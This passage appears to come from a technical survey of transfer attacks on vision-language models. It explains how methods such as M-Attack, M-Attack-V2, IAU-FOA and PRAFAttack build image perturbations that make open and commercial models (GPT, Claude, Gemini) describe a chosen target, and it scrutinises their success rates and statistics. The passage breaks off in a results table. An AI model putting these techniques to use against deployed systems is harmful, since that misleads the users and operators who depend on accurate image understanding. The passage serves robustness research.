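The weighting of the surrogates seems to matter less. IAU-FOA gives more weight to an encoder whose similarity to the target has just risen. On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, Jia and colleagues found an average success rate of 85.5% with this rule, 83.2% with weights based on current similarity, 81.7% with random weights and 80.0% with equal weights. Random weights did slightly better than equal ones, so part of the gain may come from varying the weights at all, or differences of a few points may be noise. All these versions used five surrogates, so the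 comparison doesn't show how much using an ensemble helps.

### Random crops and unstable gradients

The other main part of M-Attack is cropping. At each step, the attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the image being attacked, enlarges it to full size, and moves its features towards those of the target image. Because the crop keeps changing, the perturbation can't closely fit any single view of the image.

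The results show that the surrogate loss can be a misleading guide to transfer. Matching whole images brought the perturbed image closest to the target on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. Cropping reached a lower similarity but transferred much better. This is the overfitting that Shahgir and colleagues suspected in their larger generator. The results are also in tension with Li and colleagues' proposition in support of cropping, which says that matching parts of images can give a closer match than matching whole images.

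Running an attack for longer produces a weaker version of the same effect. IAU-FOA's average success rate on commercial models rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, fell to 82.5% after 400, and recovered to 84.5% after 500. All six models were less vulnerable at 400 steps than at 300, but the recovery suggests a noisy plateau more than steady overfitting.

Cropping only the target image failed on most images, while cropping only the attacked image was only slightly less effective than cropping both. Rotating or translating the attacked image also worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the transformation must isolate local parts of the image.

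Zhao, Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on M-Attack, later explained why cropping works and what its main weakness is. With the target fixed, they compared the gradients from two overlapping crops within the region the crops shared. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped under 80%. In M-Attack, where the target crop also changes, the gradients of successive steps were nearly orthogonal, so each step moved the perturbation in a direction almost unrelated to the previous one.

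One proposed explanation for the inconsistent gradients is the vision transformer's fixed grid of patches. If the crop moves by a few pixels, every patch contains slightly different pixels, which changes the attention between patches and therefore the gradient everywhere. The gradient is also concentrated in sharp spikes, so two gradient patterns offset by a few pixels barely overlap. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, produced a much more consistent gradient pattern.

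Their remedy, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops before each step. Suppose that each crop's gradient is the sum of a direction μ common to all crops and a remainder peculiar to that crop. If the remainder has variance σ² and the remainders of different crops have an average correlation ρ, then averaging k crops gives

variance ≤ σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

Averaging ten crops cuts the variance to a tenth if the remainders are uncorrelated, but only to 0.19σ² if their correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, no number of crops can guarantee a variance below 0.1σ². M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2. If the remainders are uncorrelated, a similarity of 0.2 between averages of ten crops implies about 0.02 between single crops, so the simple model fits the measurements fairly well.

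However, the bound applies only to the surrogates. Averaging recovers the direction that the surrogate's crops share, but this does not guarantee that the victim shares it. There is good reason to hope it does, because the victim resizes the image differently and divides it along its own grid, so anything that depends on the exact position of the surrogate's grid will probably be lost.

M-Attack-V2 also crops the target less heavily. Each new crop changes the attack's goal, and a crop that shows mostly background gives it a poor one. Instead, M-Attack-V2 adds a few images similar to the target as further goals and changes them only slightly. Zhao, Li and colleagues support this choice by deriving upper limits on how far each kind of goal can drift from the target. A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the actual drift is smaller, so the evidence for this choice has to come from the experiments.

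| Version of M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One crop per step and no extra target images | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Cropping several times and adding target images appear to help on both models, while momentum helped on one and made no clear difference on the other. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The table gives the full method 58% on GPT-6 Luna and 68% on GPT-6 Astra, but elsewhere the same paper reports 76% and 60%, and these gaps are as large as some of the effects in the table. The main tests also used only 100 image pairs, and the commercial models' answers can vary from one query to the next.

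Increasing the crops per step further, from five to 40, raised success on GPT-6 Astra from 62% to 70% but required eight times as many gradients.

### Changes of brightness and colour

IAU-FOA averages over lighting instead. At every step it makes five copies of the image, from a quarter of the original brightness to four times the original, and changes the balance of red, green and blue at random in each. The perturbation then has to work on all five copies. Jia and colleagues removed this and other components in turn, again on 100 image pairs and six commercial models:

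| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.5% |
| Simpler patch matching, which must use every group of patches | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for the surrogates | 80.0% |
| No patch matching | 69.2% |
| No changes of brightness or colour | 67.5% |

Removing the lighting changes weakened the attack most, but it also cut the number of image copies per step from five to one, so the attack lost most of its averaging as well as the variety of lighting. Admix, an older method that also uses five copies but transforms them differently, reached 81.8% in the same attack. Most of the 18-point gain is therefore available without these particular lighting changes, which outperform Admix by 3.7 points.

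This may also explain the apparent conflict with M-Attack, where colour changes did poorly. Li and colleagues used them in place of cropping, while IAU-FOA adds them to an attack that already matches patches and prepares different spatial views of the image.

The table probably makes the full method look somewhat better than it is. On 1,000 image pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models, about ten points less than on the table's 100 pairs. Jia and colleagues also chose several settings by their success on 100 pairs. The chosen settings scored 85.5% on those pairs, exactly as in the table, so the pairs were probably the same. The full method was therefore probably tuned to these images, while the reduced versions kept the same settings, which may not have suited them. This could explain gaps of four or five points, but not gaps of 16 and 18.

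### Matching patches as well as the whole image

Two images can have similar global features without sharing much detail, which is one reason to match their patch features as well. In models such as LLaVA, the language model uses only the patch features, so matching them also more directly targets the image information that affects the answer.

Deciding which patches to match is difficult. If the original shows a dog on grass and the target a car on a road, the top left patch of one does not naturally correspond to the top left patch of the other. IAU-FOA sorts each image's patch features into ten groups and represents each group by its average. It then pairs the groups using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between two groups is one minus their cosine similarity.

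Balanced optimal transport must match every group of patches fully, so a group showing grass has to match something even if nothing in the target resembles it. Jia and colleagues argue that these forced matches lead the attack towards accidental similarities on one surrogate model. Their adaptive form lets groups without a good match stay partly unmatched. Average success on three commercial models was 70.3% without patch matching, 82.3% with balanced matching and 86.0% with the adaptive form, so balanced matching alone gave about three-quarters of the total gain.

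They also prove a theorem comparing balanced matching with indiscriminate matching, which pairs every group equally with every other. It has two main assumptions. First, the ten groups have a correct one-to-one pairing, and on the surrogate every wrong pairing has a cost at least Δ higher than the correct one. Second, the surrogate gradient that strengthens a correct pair has a positive inner product with the victim's gradient, while the inner product for a wrong pair is negative, or at least clearly lower. Under these assumptions, and for a small enough step, balanced matching improves the victim's score more than indiscriminate matching.

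The second assumption is the first-order condition for transfer itself, so the theorem cannot explain why the two models' gradients agree. It shows only that if they agree about correct matches, finding those matches helps transfer. The first assumption is also strong, since with IAU-FOA's settings the result requires Δ to exceed about 0.26 even in the best case, which is a wide gap on a cosine scale.

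The theorem also covers only one ordinary gradient step, whereas IAU-FOA takes hundreds of sign steps. It applies to balanced matching but not the adaptive form, and it doesn't compare patch matching with using the global feature alone. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that taking signs can cancel the advantage, and that the proof doesn't establish whether any particular commercial model meets the assumptions. They construct a small artificial example in which a sign step works, but present it only as proof that such cases exist.

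### Whether the perturbation falls in the right place

Another explanation focuses on where the image is perturbed. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied untargeted attacks. For such an attack to transfer, they say, the perturbation must change the features from the victim's encoder, and that change must then alter the language model's answer. They argue that existing attacks often fail because they concentrate the perturbation on parts of the image that matter to the surrogate but not to the victim.

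Researchers took the 20% of patches that each model treated as most important and measured the overlap between models as the shared area divided by the combined area. The overlap was 0.156 for CLIP-L and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and 0.112 for CLIP-L and LLaVA-1.5. Two random sets of patches would overlap by about 0.111, so the second figure is no better than chance. The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when the researchers used Grad-ECLIP, a method that finds the patches most responsible for CLIP's match between an image and its caption. Hiding those patches also removed more of the important words from the models' captions than hiding the same number at random.

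The chance-level figure is a problem for this account because LLaVA-1.5's own encoder is a version of CLIP-L. Attacks on that encoder severely degrade LLaVA's captions, as Mei and colleagues showed, even though the two maps of important patches have almost nothing in common. Agreement between such maps therefore can't be necessary for an attack to work. It might still matter for transfer, where the perturbation affects the victim's features less strongly and its placement could matter more.

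Zhang and colleagues built an attack that concentrates the perturbation on the patches Grad-ECLIP selects. Its formula fixes the average change per pixel, not the maximum. Suppose the average is 8 levels, with half of this budget spread evenly over the image and the other half added to a fifth of it. The background may then change by 4 levels and the selected region by 24. This exceeds the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8 levels, so comparing the attack with ordinary PGD at the same nominal ε would not isolate the benefit of better placement.

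### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The accounts are less distinct than their authors' arguments suggest. Random crops overlap most in the middle of an image, where Li and colleagues observed that M-Attack's perturbations build up detail and where photographs often have their subject. Cropping could therefore work because it steadies the gradient, adds detail from the target, or happens to put the perturbation on the subject. Photographs with the subject near an edge would help to separate the last explanation from the other two. If placement explains the effect, cropping should help less on those images.

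If unstable gradients explain why averaging over crops helps, the benefit should be much smaller when the surrogate is a convolutional network, because ResNet-50's gradients show little of the instability that M-Attack-V2 corrects. If the benefit were just as large, the patch grid would not be the main reason for it.

To test whether transfer depends on recognisable detail, researchers could put the perturbation alone on a plain grey background and feed it to an encoder from an unrelated family. If that encoder's response predicts which images will fool the victim model, the perturbation carries features of the target that do not depend on the original picture. To test the claim about placement, researchers would need to compare the regions that Grad-ECLIP selects with random regions of the same size, under a strict per-pixel limit.

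The most direct test, possible only on open victims, is to compute Σᵢ vᵢ · sign(sᵢ) at each step, with and without extra surrogates, crops, lighting changes and patch matching. If each technique works by bringing the surrogate's gradient closer to the victim's, adding it should increase this sum, and the increase should predict how much the success rate improves. A technique that raised the success rate but left the sum unchanged would need another explanation, such as leading the attack to a part of the allowed region where the victim is easier to fool.

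## What transfers between open models

Open models are best for measuring transfer because anyone can download the target model, keep its version fixed and repeat the test. Published success rates range from almost zero to about 90% of images. Much of that range comes from differences between the attacks, but some comes from differences in success criteria and test images.

### How papers count a success

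For targeted attacks, most recent papers have a judge model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the victim's captions of the adversarial and target images agree. Shahgir and colleagues give their judge nearly the same instructions as *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PRAFAttack. (A different Wang and colleagues developed Attention Hijacking.) The judge should ignore fine details. Captions score 0.5 to 0.7 if they share a subject but differ in perspective or leave things out, and 0.3 to 0.5 if they share only a general theme.

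The usual threshold of 0.5 therefore tests whether the victim named the right subject. Wang and colleagues also report stricter thresholds. The table averages their results over six open models, with 1,000 image pairs and a bound of 16 levels.

| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3% | 35.9% | 28.8% | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| MPCAttack | 79.9% | 60.0% | 49.9% | 31.4% | 11.4% |
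| PRAFAttack | 87.7% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 44.5% | 18.7% |

Even the best attack usually conveys the subject but seldom the whole description. As the threshold gets stricter, the ratio of PRAFAttack's success rate to MPCAttack's rises from 1.1 to 1.6, which fits Wang and colleagues' statement that PRAFAttack's advantage grows. But the gap in percentage points peaks at about 14 at a threshold of 0.7 and is no larger at 0.9 than at 0.5.

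Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra rescore 36,000 caption pairs that Qwen3.8-27B had already scored. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. Switching judges raised the success rate of PRAFAttack with five surrogates from 72.6% to 82.4% on the same images and captions. A ten-point gap between papers that used different judges may therefore be due entirely to the judges.

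The rule rarely counts an accidental match as a success. Some attacks in these comparisons succeed well under 1% of the time, so captions of two unrelated pictures hardly ever reach 0.5.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions another rule, keyword matching, which checks the victim's reply for words from the target's description. It needs no judge, but it can miss a correct paraphrase, such as "automobile" for "car".

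Zhang and colleagues define success for untargeted attacks on classification and question answering as turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Their classification results don't seem to follow this definition, because they also list success rates for clean images. These range from 7.2% on LLaVA to 54.0% on OpenFlamingo among the open models. A clean image has no perturbation that could change a correct answer, so these rates probably count every wrong answer. If so, the 100% they report for VT-Attack on OpenFlamingo includes many images that the model would have got wrong anyway.

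### Sampling error

A success rate also depends on which images a paper happened to pick. If an attack's true success rate is p and the test uses n independent image pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.3 with 1,000. The measured rate will fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so a result of 80% on 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 72% to 88%.

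Averaging over several victim models doesn't fully make up for a small sample, because every model is tested on the same pairs, and a sample that is easy for one will probably be easy for the others. In the tests that Wang and colleagues used to study PRAFAttack's settings, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of 100 pairs, averaged over four open models. On 1,000 pairs, its average success rate against the same models was 88.6%, and the rate was lower for each model. The drop may not be due only to chance. As with IAU-FOA, comparing settings on only 100 pairs may have made the attack look better than it is.

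Comparisons between attacks are more precise when both use the same pairs. Suppose attack B succeeds on b pairs where attack A fails, and fails on c pairs where A succeeds. The difference between their success rates is then

(b − c) / n

and the pairs on which they agree drop out. Shahgir and colleagues tested PRAFAttack in this way on 3,000 pairs, with and without a starting point from SPARK. On Qwen3-VL, the SPARK start raised success from 62.6% to 72.1%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 7.8 to 11.2 points. Separate samples of the same size would have given an interval about 40% wider.

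The width of that interval also implies that about 17% of pairs went from failure to success and about 7% went from success to failure. Some of these changes may come from the victim model, which samples its words partly at random. This randomness largely cancels out in an average. When Shahgir and colleagues generated new replies to SPARK's perturbations, average success over six models fell from 53.4% to 53.2%.

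### Eight attacks on the same images

Jia and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing eight attacks on six open models with the same 1,000 pairs. All the attacks had a bound of 16 levels except AdvDiffVLM, which makes its changes with an image generator and has no such limit. FOA is the earlier version of their attack, IAU-FOA. The table shows results for four of the models and the average of all six.

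| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | InternVL3-78B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| AnyAttack | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 30.9% | 31.4% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 28.9% |
| M-Attack | 56.9% | 57.1% | 68.0% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| FOA | 57.5% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
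| MPCAttack | 69.7% | 71.4% | 83.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| IAU-FOA | 82.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.3% |

A larger language model evidently gives little protection. IAU-FOA's success rates on the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL are almost identical, and PRAFAttack's are too, at 86.0% and 85.9%. This makes sense for attacks that work through the vision encoder, because most of the extra parameters in a larger vision-language model are in the language model, which never receives the pixels.

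The failed attacks serve as a control. COA, which uses a single surrogate, succeeded on 0.1% to 0.3% of pairs in Wang and colleagues' tests. Their image-quality measurements imply that COA changed a typical pixel value by about 11 levels, compared with about 10 for PRAFAttack. A change of that size makes a victim model describe the target only if its directions are well chosen.

Those measurements also show that attacks with the same bound can change an image by different amounts. With a bound of 16 levels, MPCAttack's typical change was about 12 and M-Attack's was about 9. MPCAttack also scored worst of the eight attacks on SSIM, a measure of how well an image keeps its visible structure, so its advantage over M-Attack came with more visible damage to the picture.

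### How much of the ranking comes from the surrogates

Jia and colleagues say that every attack except AdvDiffVLM used the same five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They ran three of the older attacks with each attack's usual CLIP encoders, then with InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 added. The table compares the results on InternVL3-78B.

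| Attack | Wang and colleagues, usual surrogates | Wang and colleagues, with two added | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 43.1% | 66.1% | 44.0% |
| FOA | 48.2% | 67.2% | 49.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.3% | 76.2% | 64.8% |

All three of Jia and colleagues' figures are within a point of the results with the usual surrogates and at least 11 points below those with the other surrogates, so they may have run the older attacks with only the usual ones. If so, part of IAU-FOA's lead in the large comparison comes from better surrogates.

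This would be consistent with the drop in PRAFAttack's lead. Averaged over six open models, PRAFAttack was 31 points ahead of M-Attack when each used its usual surrogates, but 20 points ahead when M-Attack had the two extra ones. Its lead over M-Attack-V2 fell from 13 points to 9.

MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack-V2 depends even more on the surrogates. MPCAttack led by 5.5 points when each attack used its usual surrogates, but by only about one point after M-Attack-V2 got the extra encoders. When Shahgir and colleagues gave both attacks the same three surrogates, M-Attack-V2 led by 50.5% to 48.5%.

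A shared family name is evidently a poor guide to how similar two encoders are. The extra surrogates, which included InternVL3-1B, helped M-Attack most on InternVL3-78B, by 23 points compared with 7.5 to 11.4 on the other victims. The shared family is the natural explanation, but InternVL3.5-14B is also a close relative of InternVL3-1B, and the gain there was the smallest of the six.

Much of PRAFAttack's remaining lead probably comes from using the surrogates' middle layers. Most earlier attacks match only features from an encoder's last layer. PRAFAttack also matches features from earlier layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the last layer's gradient. Within each selected layer, it uses only the 60% of patches that already match best. It also starts with a coarse version of the target image, 56 pixels wide, and sharpens it in two stages to 224 pixels.

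Wang and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn and tested on 100 pairs. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, success fell from 92% to 77% without the middle layers, to 86% without the choice of patches, and to 88% without the coarse-to-fine target. On LLaVA-1.6-13B, no removal lowered success by more than 4 points. With 100 pairs, only the 15-point drop on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is clearly larger than sampling error.

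### Newer victims and different pictures

Shahgir and colleagues ran PRAFAttack against a more recent set of open models. They used image pairs from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Each test used 1,000 pairs, 300 steps and a perturbation bound of 16 levels.

| Victim | ImageNet, 3 surrogates | ImageNet, 5 surrogates | ObjectNet, 3 surrogates | ObjectNet, 5 surrogates |
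|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.9% | 79.4% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.1% | 77.9% | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.4% | 79.2% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 64.1% | 74.0% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 61.3% | 70.0% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 43.8% | 55.1% | 29.9% | 34.1% |
| Average | 61.6% | 72.6% | 43.0% | 53.6% |

Phi-4-reasoning-vision has the lowest rate in every column. Its encoder may differ more from the surrogates than the other victims' encoders do. Alternatively, its captions may be vague or inconsistent, which would give it low similarity scores even if the attack worked on its encoder. Having each victim caption the same clean target image twice would help to distinguish these explanations, because the similarity between the two captions would show the highest score that any attack could reasonably reach.

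PRAFAttack averages 72.6% with five surrogates here, compared with 87.7% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which used the same surrogates, bound and number of steps. The choice of judge alone could account for about two-thirds of the gap, since using GPT-6.1 Terra's scores would raise the average here to 82.4%. The image pairs also differed, so the gap does not show that newer models resist the attack better.

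The type of picture clearly affects transfer. With three surrogates, PRAFAttack scored 18.6 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The target images are probably part of the reason, since an encoder that identifies an object with less confidence gives the attack a less distinct set of features to copy. The judge's strictness also affects the gap, which with five surrogates was 19.0 points under Qwen3.8-27B and 13.8 under GPT-6.1 Terra.

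### Halving the bound

For PRAFAttack, reducing the bound from 16 levels to 8 reduces transfer much more than changing the images does. The next table shows PRAFAttack and SPARK on their own, with results averaged over the same six victim models and using three surrogates. SPARK was trained separately for each bound on images from 800 ImageNet classes, and the "other classes" are 200 it never trained on.

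| Attack | Bound | ImageNet | ImageNet, other classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 16 levels | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| PRAFAttack | 8 levels | 22.5% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| SPARK | 16 levels | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK | 8 levels | 22.1% | 15.7% | 8.9% |

Halving the perturbation bound removed about two-thirds of PRAFAttack's successes on ImageNet. Success depends on passing a threshold, which helps explain why the drop is more than half. If a perturbation moves the victim model's features only half as far towards the target, the original subject will often still be the best description of the picture, and the attack counts as a failure.

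Shrinking a perturbation made at 16 levels also works poorly. When Shahgir and colleagues halved every value in SPARK's 16-level perturbations, success on ImageNet dropped from 53.4% to 2.6%. The version trained at 8 levels reached 22.1%, so the smaller bound evidently requires a different pattern of changes.

SPARK's success rate falls more than PRAFAttack's when the images change, because SPARK relies on what it learned from its training images. At 16 levels, SPARK's rate was 63% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while PRAFAttack's was 30% lower. PRAFAttack does no training, so the distinction between training classes and "other classes" doesn't apply to it. The difference of about 3 points between its two ImageNet results therefore roughly indicates how much a success rate can change with the choice of classes.

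### Making the caption wrong

An untargeted attack should transfer more easily, since any wrong answer will do. Zhang and colleagues tested several such attacks on photograph captions at a nominal bound of 8 levels, and used another model to judge whether the attacks succeeded. VT-Attack and their own Grounding-Driven Attack used a single CLIP-L encoder as the surrogate. Grounding-Driven Attack has a looser limit than the others because it can exceed 8 levels in the regions it selects. The last column shows Schlarmann and Hein's end-to-end attack, which used BLIP-2 as its surrogate.

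| Victim | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack | End-to-end attack on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 28.4% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% | 26.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 28.2% | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 27.6% | 38.6% | 84.4% (white-box) |

OpenFlamingo's result is weak evidence about transfer, because its vision encoder is a CLIP-L model, probably the same one used as the surrogate. VT-Attack's success rate was less than half as high on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a version of CLIP-L for larger images, and lower again on the models with less closely related encoders. Similarly, the end-to-end attack succeeded on 84.4% of images on BLIP-2, where it had exact gradients, but on fewer than 30% on four of the other five victims.

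Even these modest rates may overstate the effect. The captioning test has no success rate for clean images, so we can't tell how often the judge would call a caption wrong without any attack. The weakest attacks scored between 13% and 19% on every victim except OpenFlamingo, and some of that could be ordinary captioning errors. If so, VT-Attack's 28% on Kimi-VL would be a small effect.

The wrong captions may also be only slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each caption matched the clean image. VT-Attack lowered this similarity by 0.126 on OpenFlamingo but by only 0.012 on LLaVA-1.5. The judge still counted the attack as successful on 46% of the LLaVA images. Many of those captions probably described roughly the right scene but got a detail wrong.

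A targeted success is stronger evidence of transfer than an untargeted one. When the victim model's caption describes the subject the attacker chose, that subject has replaced the picture's main content in the caption, and two unrelated captions almost never agree by chance.

### Making the model misread text

The caption test can't distinguish getting a victim to recognize a street sign from getting it to read particular words on the sign, because the judge ignores fine details and the victim's caption is limited to about 20 words. An attack could count as a success if the victim reports "a sign with text on it", even if none of the words transferred.

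There is some evidence that text is harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues report that PRAFAttack performs poorly when the target image is full of dense text and the original has strong textures, such as a bold black-and-white pattern. They suggest that such a target has no clear layout for the coarse early stages to copy. A page of print shrunk to 56 pixels wide is little more than grey bands. The explanation is plausible, but they illustrate it with one example and give no failure rate for text. A direct test would be to run the attack on pairs of signs with different wording and check whether the victim model reads out the target's words.

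### One perturbation for many images

Nearly all the targeted attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. The exception, AnyAttack, doesn't use the original image as an input and rarely succeeded. A universal perturbation is a single array that an attacker can add to any image. In the targeted version that Lu and colleagues study, it should make every image look like the same target to models the attacker has never seen. It therefore has to transfer to both new models and new images.

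Ordinary perturbations usually fail on images they weren't made for. Lu and colleagues give an example in which an FOA perturbation with a cat as its target works on the original image but not on an unseen one. They attribute the failure to FOA's use of shadows in the original image, which the new image doesn't have.

The straight-line argument behind the sign step shows why a shared perturbation is at a disadvantage. Write g(x) for the gradient of the attacker's score on image x, and E for the average over images. The best average gains for separate perturbations and for a single shared one are

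separate: ε · E‖g(x)‖₁  and  shared: ε · ‖E g(x)‖₁

A shared perturbation can never gain more than separate perturbations for each image, and it gains as much only if each pixel value's gradient has the same sign on every image. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +1 on 60% of images and −1 on the other 40%. Separate perturbations gain ε from that value on every image, while a shared one gains 0.2ε on average. A universal perturbation therefore has to rely on effects common to nearly all images.

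The search is also noisier. At each step, the attack picks a random source image, a random crop of that image and a random crop of the target. Lu and colleagues steady it by averaging over m crops of the target, and they prove that with independent crops this divides the variance of the gradient by m. The proof holds the source image fixed, however. If the source s also changes at random, the variance for one source crop per step is

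Var(E[g | s]) + (1/m) · E[Var(g | s)]

where s stands for the source image together with its crop. More target crops reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, the attack would have to average over more source images at each step. One of the m crops in their method is also fixed on the part of the target that gets the most attention from the surrogate. This gives the search a stable reference point, but the average is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the original goal.

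Each new target needs a new universal perturbation, which the attacker may have to make from fewer than 20 source images. With so few images, the result depends heavily on where the search starts, so Lu and colleagues learn a starting perturbation from many different targets. Fifty steps from that start did about as well as, or better than, 300 steps without it. Their main gains are on commercial models, so those results don't show how well a targeted universal perturbation would transfer between open models.

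## What transfers to closed commercial systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an outsider can only submit an image and read the reply. Published success rates for targeted attacks on these models range from 0% to 97%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between attacks and between models, but much of it comes from how researchers ran the tests.

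### From Bard to GPT-4o

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) describes an early attempt to transfer an attack to a closed commercial system, Google's chatbot at the time. Li and colleagues report a 22% success rate and a 5% rejection rate for the paper's attack, SSA-CWA.

The attacks of that period did badly on the next generation of models. When Li and colleagues ran SSA-CWA with chosen target images and a perturbation bound of 16 levels, it succeeded on 9% of images with GPT-4o, 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The image-matching attack that Zhao, Pang and colleagues published in 2023 never exceeded 2%.

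M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025, was a large improvement. At the same bound, it succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, and 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These figures come from 100 images, and any similarity score above 0.3 counted as a success. Li and colleagues also labelled each target image by hand with several keywords and checked how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. The 2023 attack that almost always failed still matched a quarter of the keywords 4% to 9% of the time, so some matches at that threshold are accidental.

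The next table shows how M-Attack's success depended on the bound, again with 100 images and a threshold of 0.3.

| Bound | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 levels | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Halving the bound from 16 levels to 8 lowered M-Attack's success rate only slightly on GPT-4o, because the rate was close to its maximum at 16. On Claude, it cut the success rate by more than four-fifths. The 82% success rate on GPT-4o at 8 levels is therefore a poor guide to how well M-Attack would work at that bound on a model it fools less easily.

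### Why M-Attack's success rate fell

Jia and colleagues retested M-Attack on newer models, using 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5, and found success rates of 28.5% on GPT-5.5 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues had already run a test of the same size and reported results at several thresholds, so readers can trace the drop on OpenAI's models in stages.

| Model | Images | Threshold | M-Attack's success |
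|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 28.5% |

The total drop is 66.5 points. About 8 of them came with the larger set of images and 25 with the stricter threshold. The other 33 came with the change of model, though the two groups may also have used different target images.

The threshold matters a lot because about a quarter of the GPT-4o images scored between 0.3 and 0.5, the band for captions that share only a general theme. A low threshold also makes weak attacks look closer to strong ones. AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o was 41.9% at 0.3 and 8.2% at 0.5, while M-Attack's was about twice as high at 0.3 and more than seven times as high at 0.5.

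The surrogate models cannot explain the drop. Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack either with its usual three surrogates or with two more, which made it stronger on open models.

The retest looks quite different when the other providers are included. This table uses a threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 images throughout.

| Provider | Older model | M-Attack | Newer models | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 61.4% | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 21.9%, 28.5% |
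| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.4% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash | 31.2%, 30.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 | 42.5%, 53.5% |

M-Attack averaged 37.1% on the three older models and 34.8% on the six newer ones, but it became much less effective on GPT and much more effective on Claude. A harder set of images or a stricter judge would have lowered the rates for every provider, so these opposite changes suggest that the models themselves changed. Extra surrogates, if Jia and colleagues did use them, might explain some of the rise on Claude.

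Zhao, Li and colleagues, who developed M-Attack, found the same reversal. Using the original threshold of 0.3, they report that the attack succeeded on 40% of images with GPT-6.1 Sol, 40% with GPT-6 Astra and 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its success rate on OpenAI's models fell from about 95% to 40%, while its rate on Claude Sonnet models rose from 29–37% to 85%. The claim of more than 90% was accurate for the models and criterion it described, but it is weak evidence of how well the attack works on OpenAI's current models.

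### Current success rates

Newer attacks do considerably better than M-Attack. Jia and colleagues tested three of them on eleven commercial models, six in their main comparison and five newer ones in August 2026. Every test used the same 1,000 image pairs, a perturbation bound of 16 levels, and GPT-4o as the judge with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
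| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
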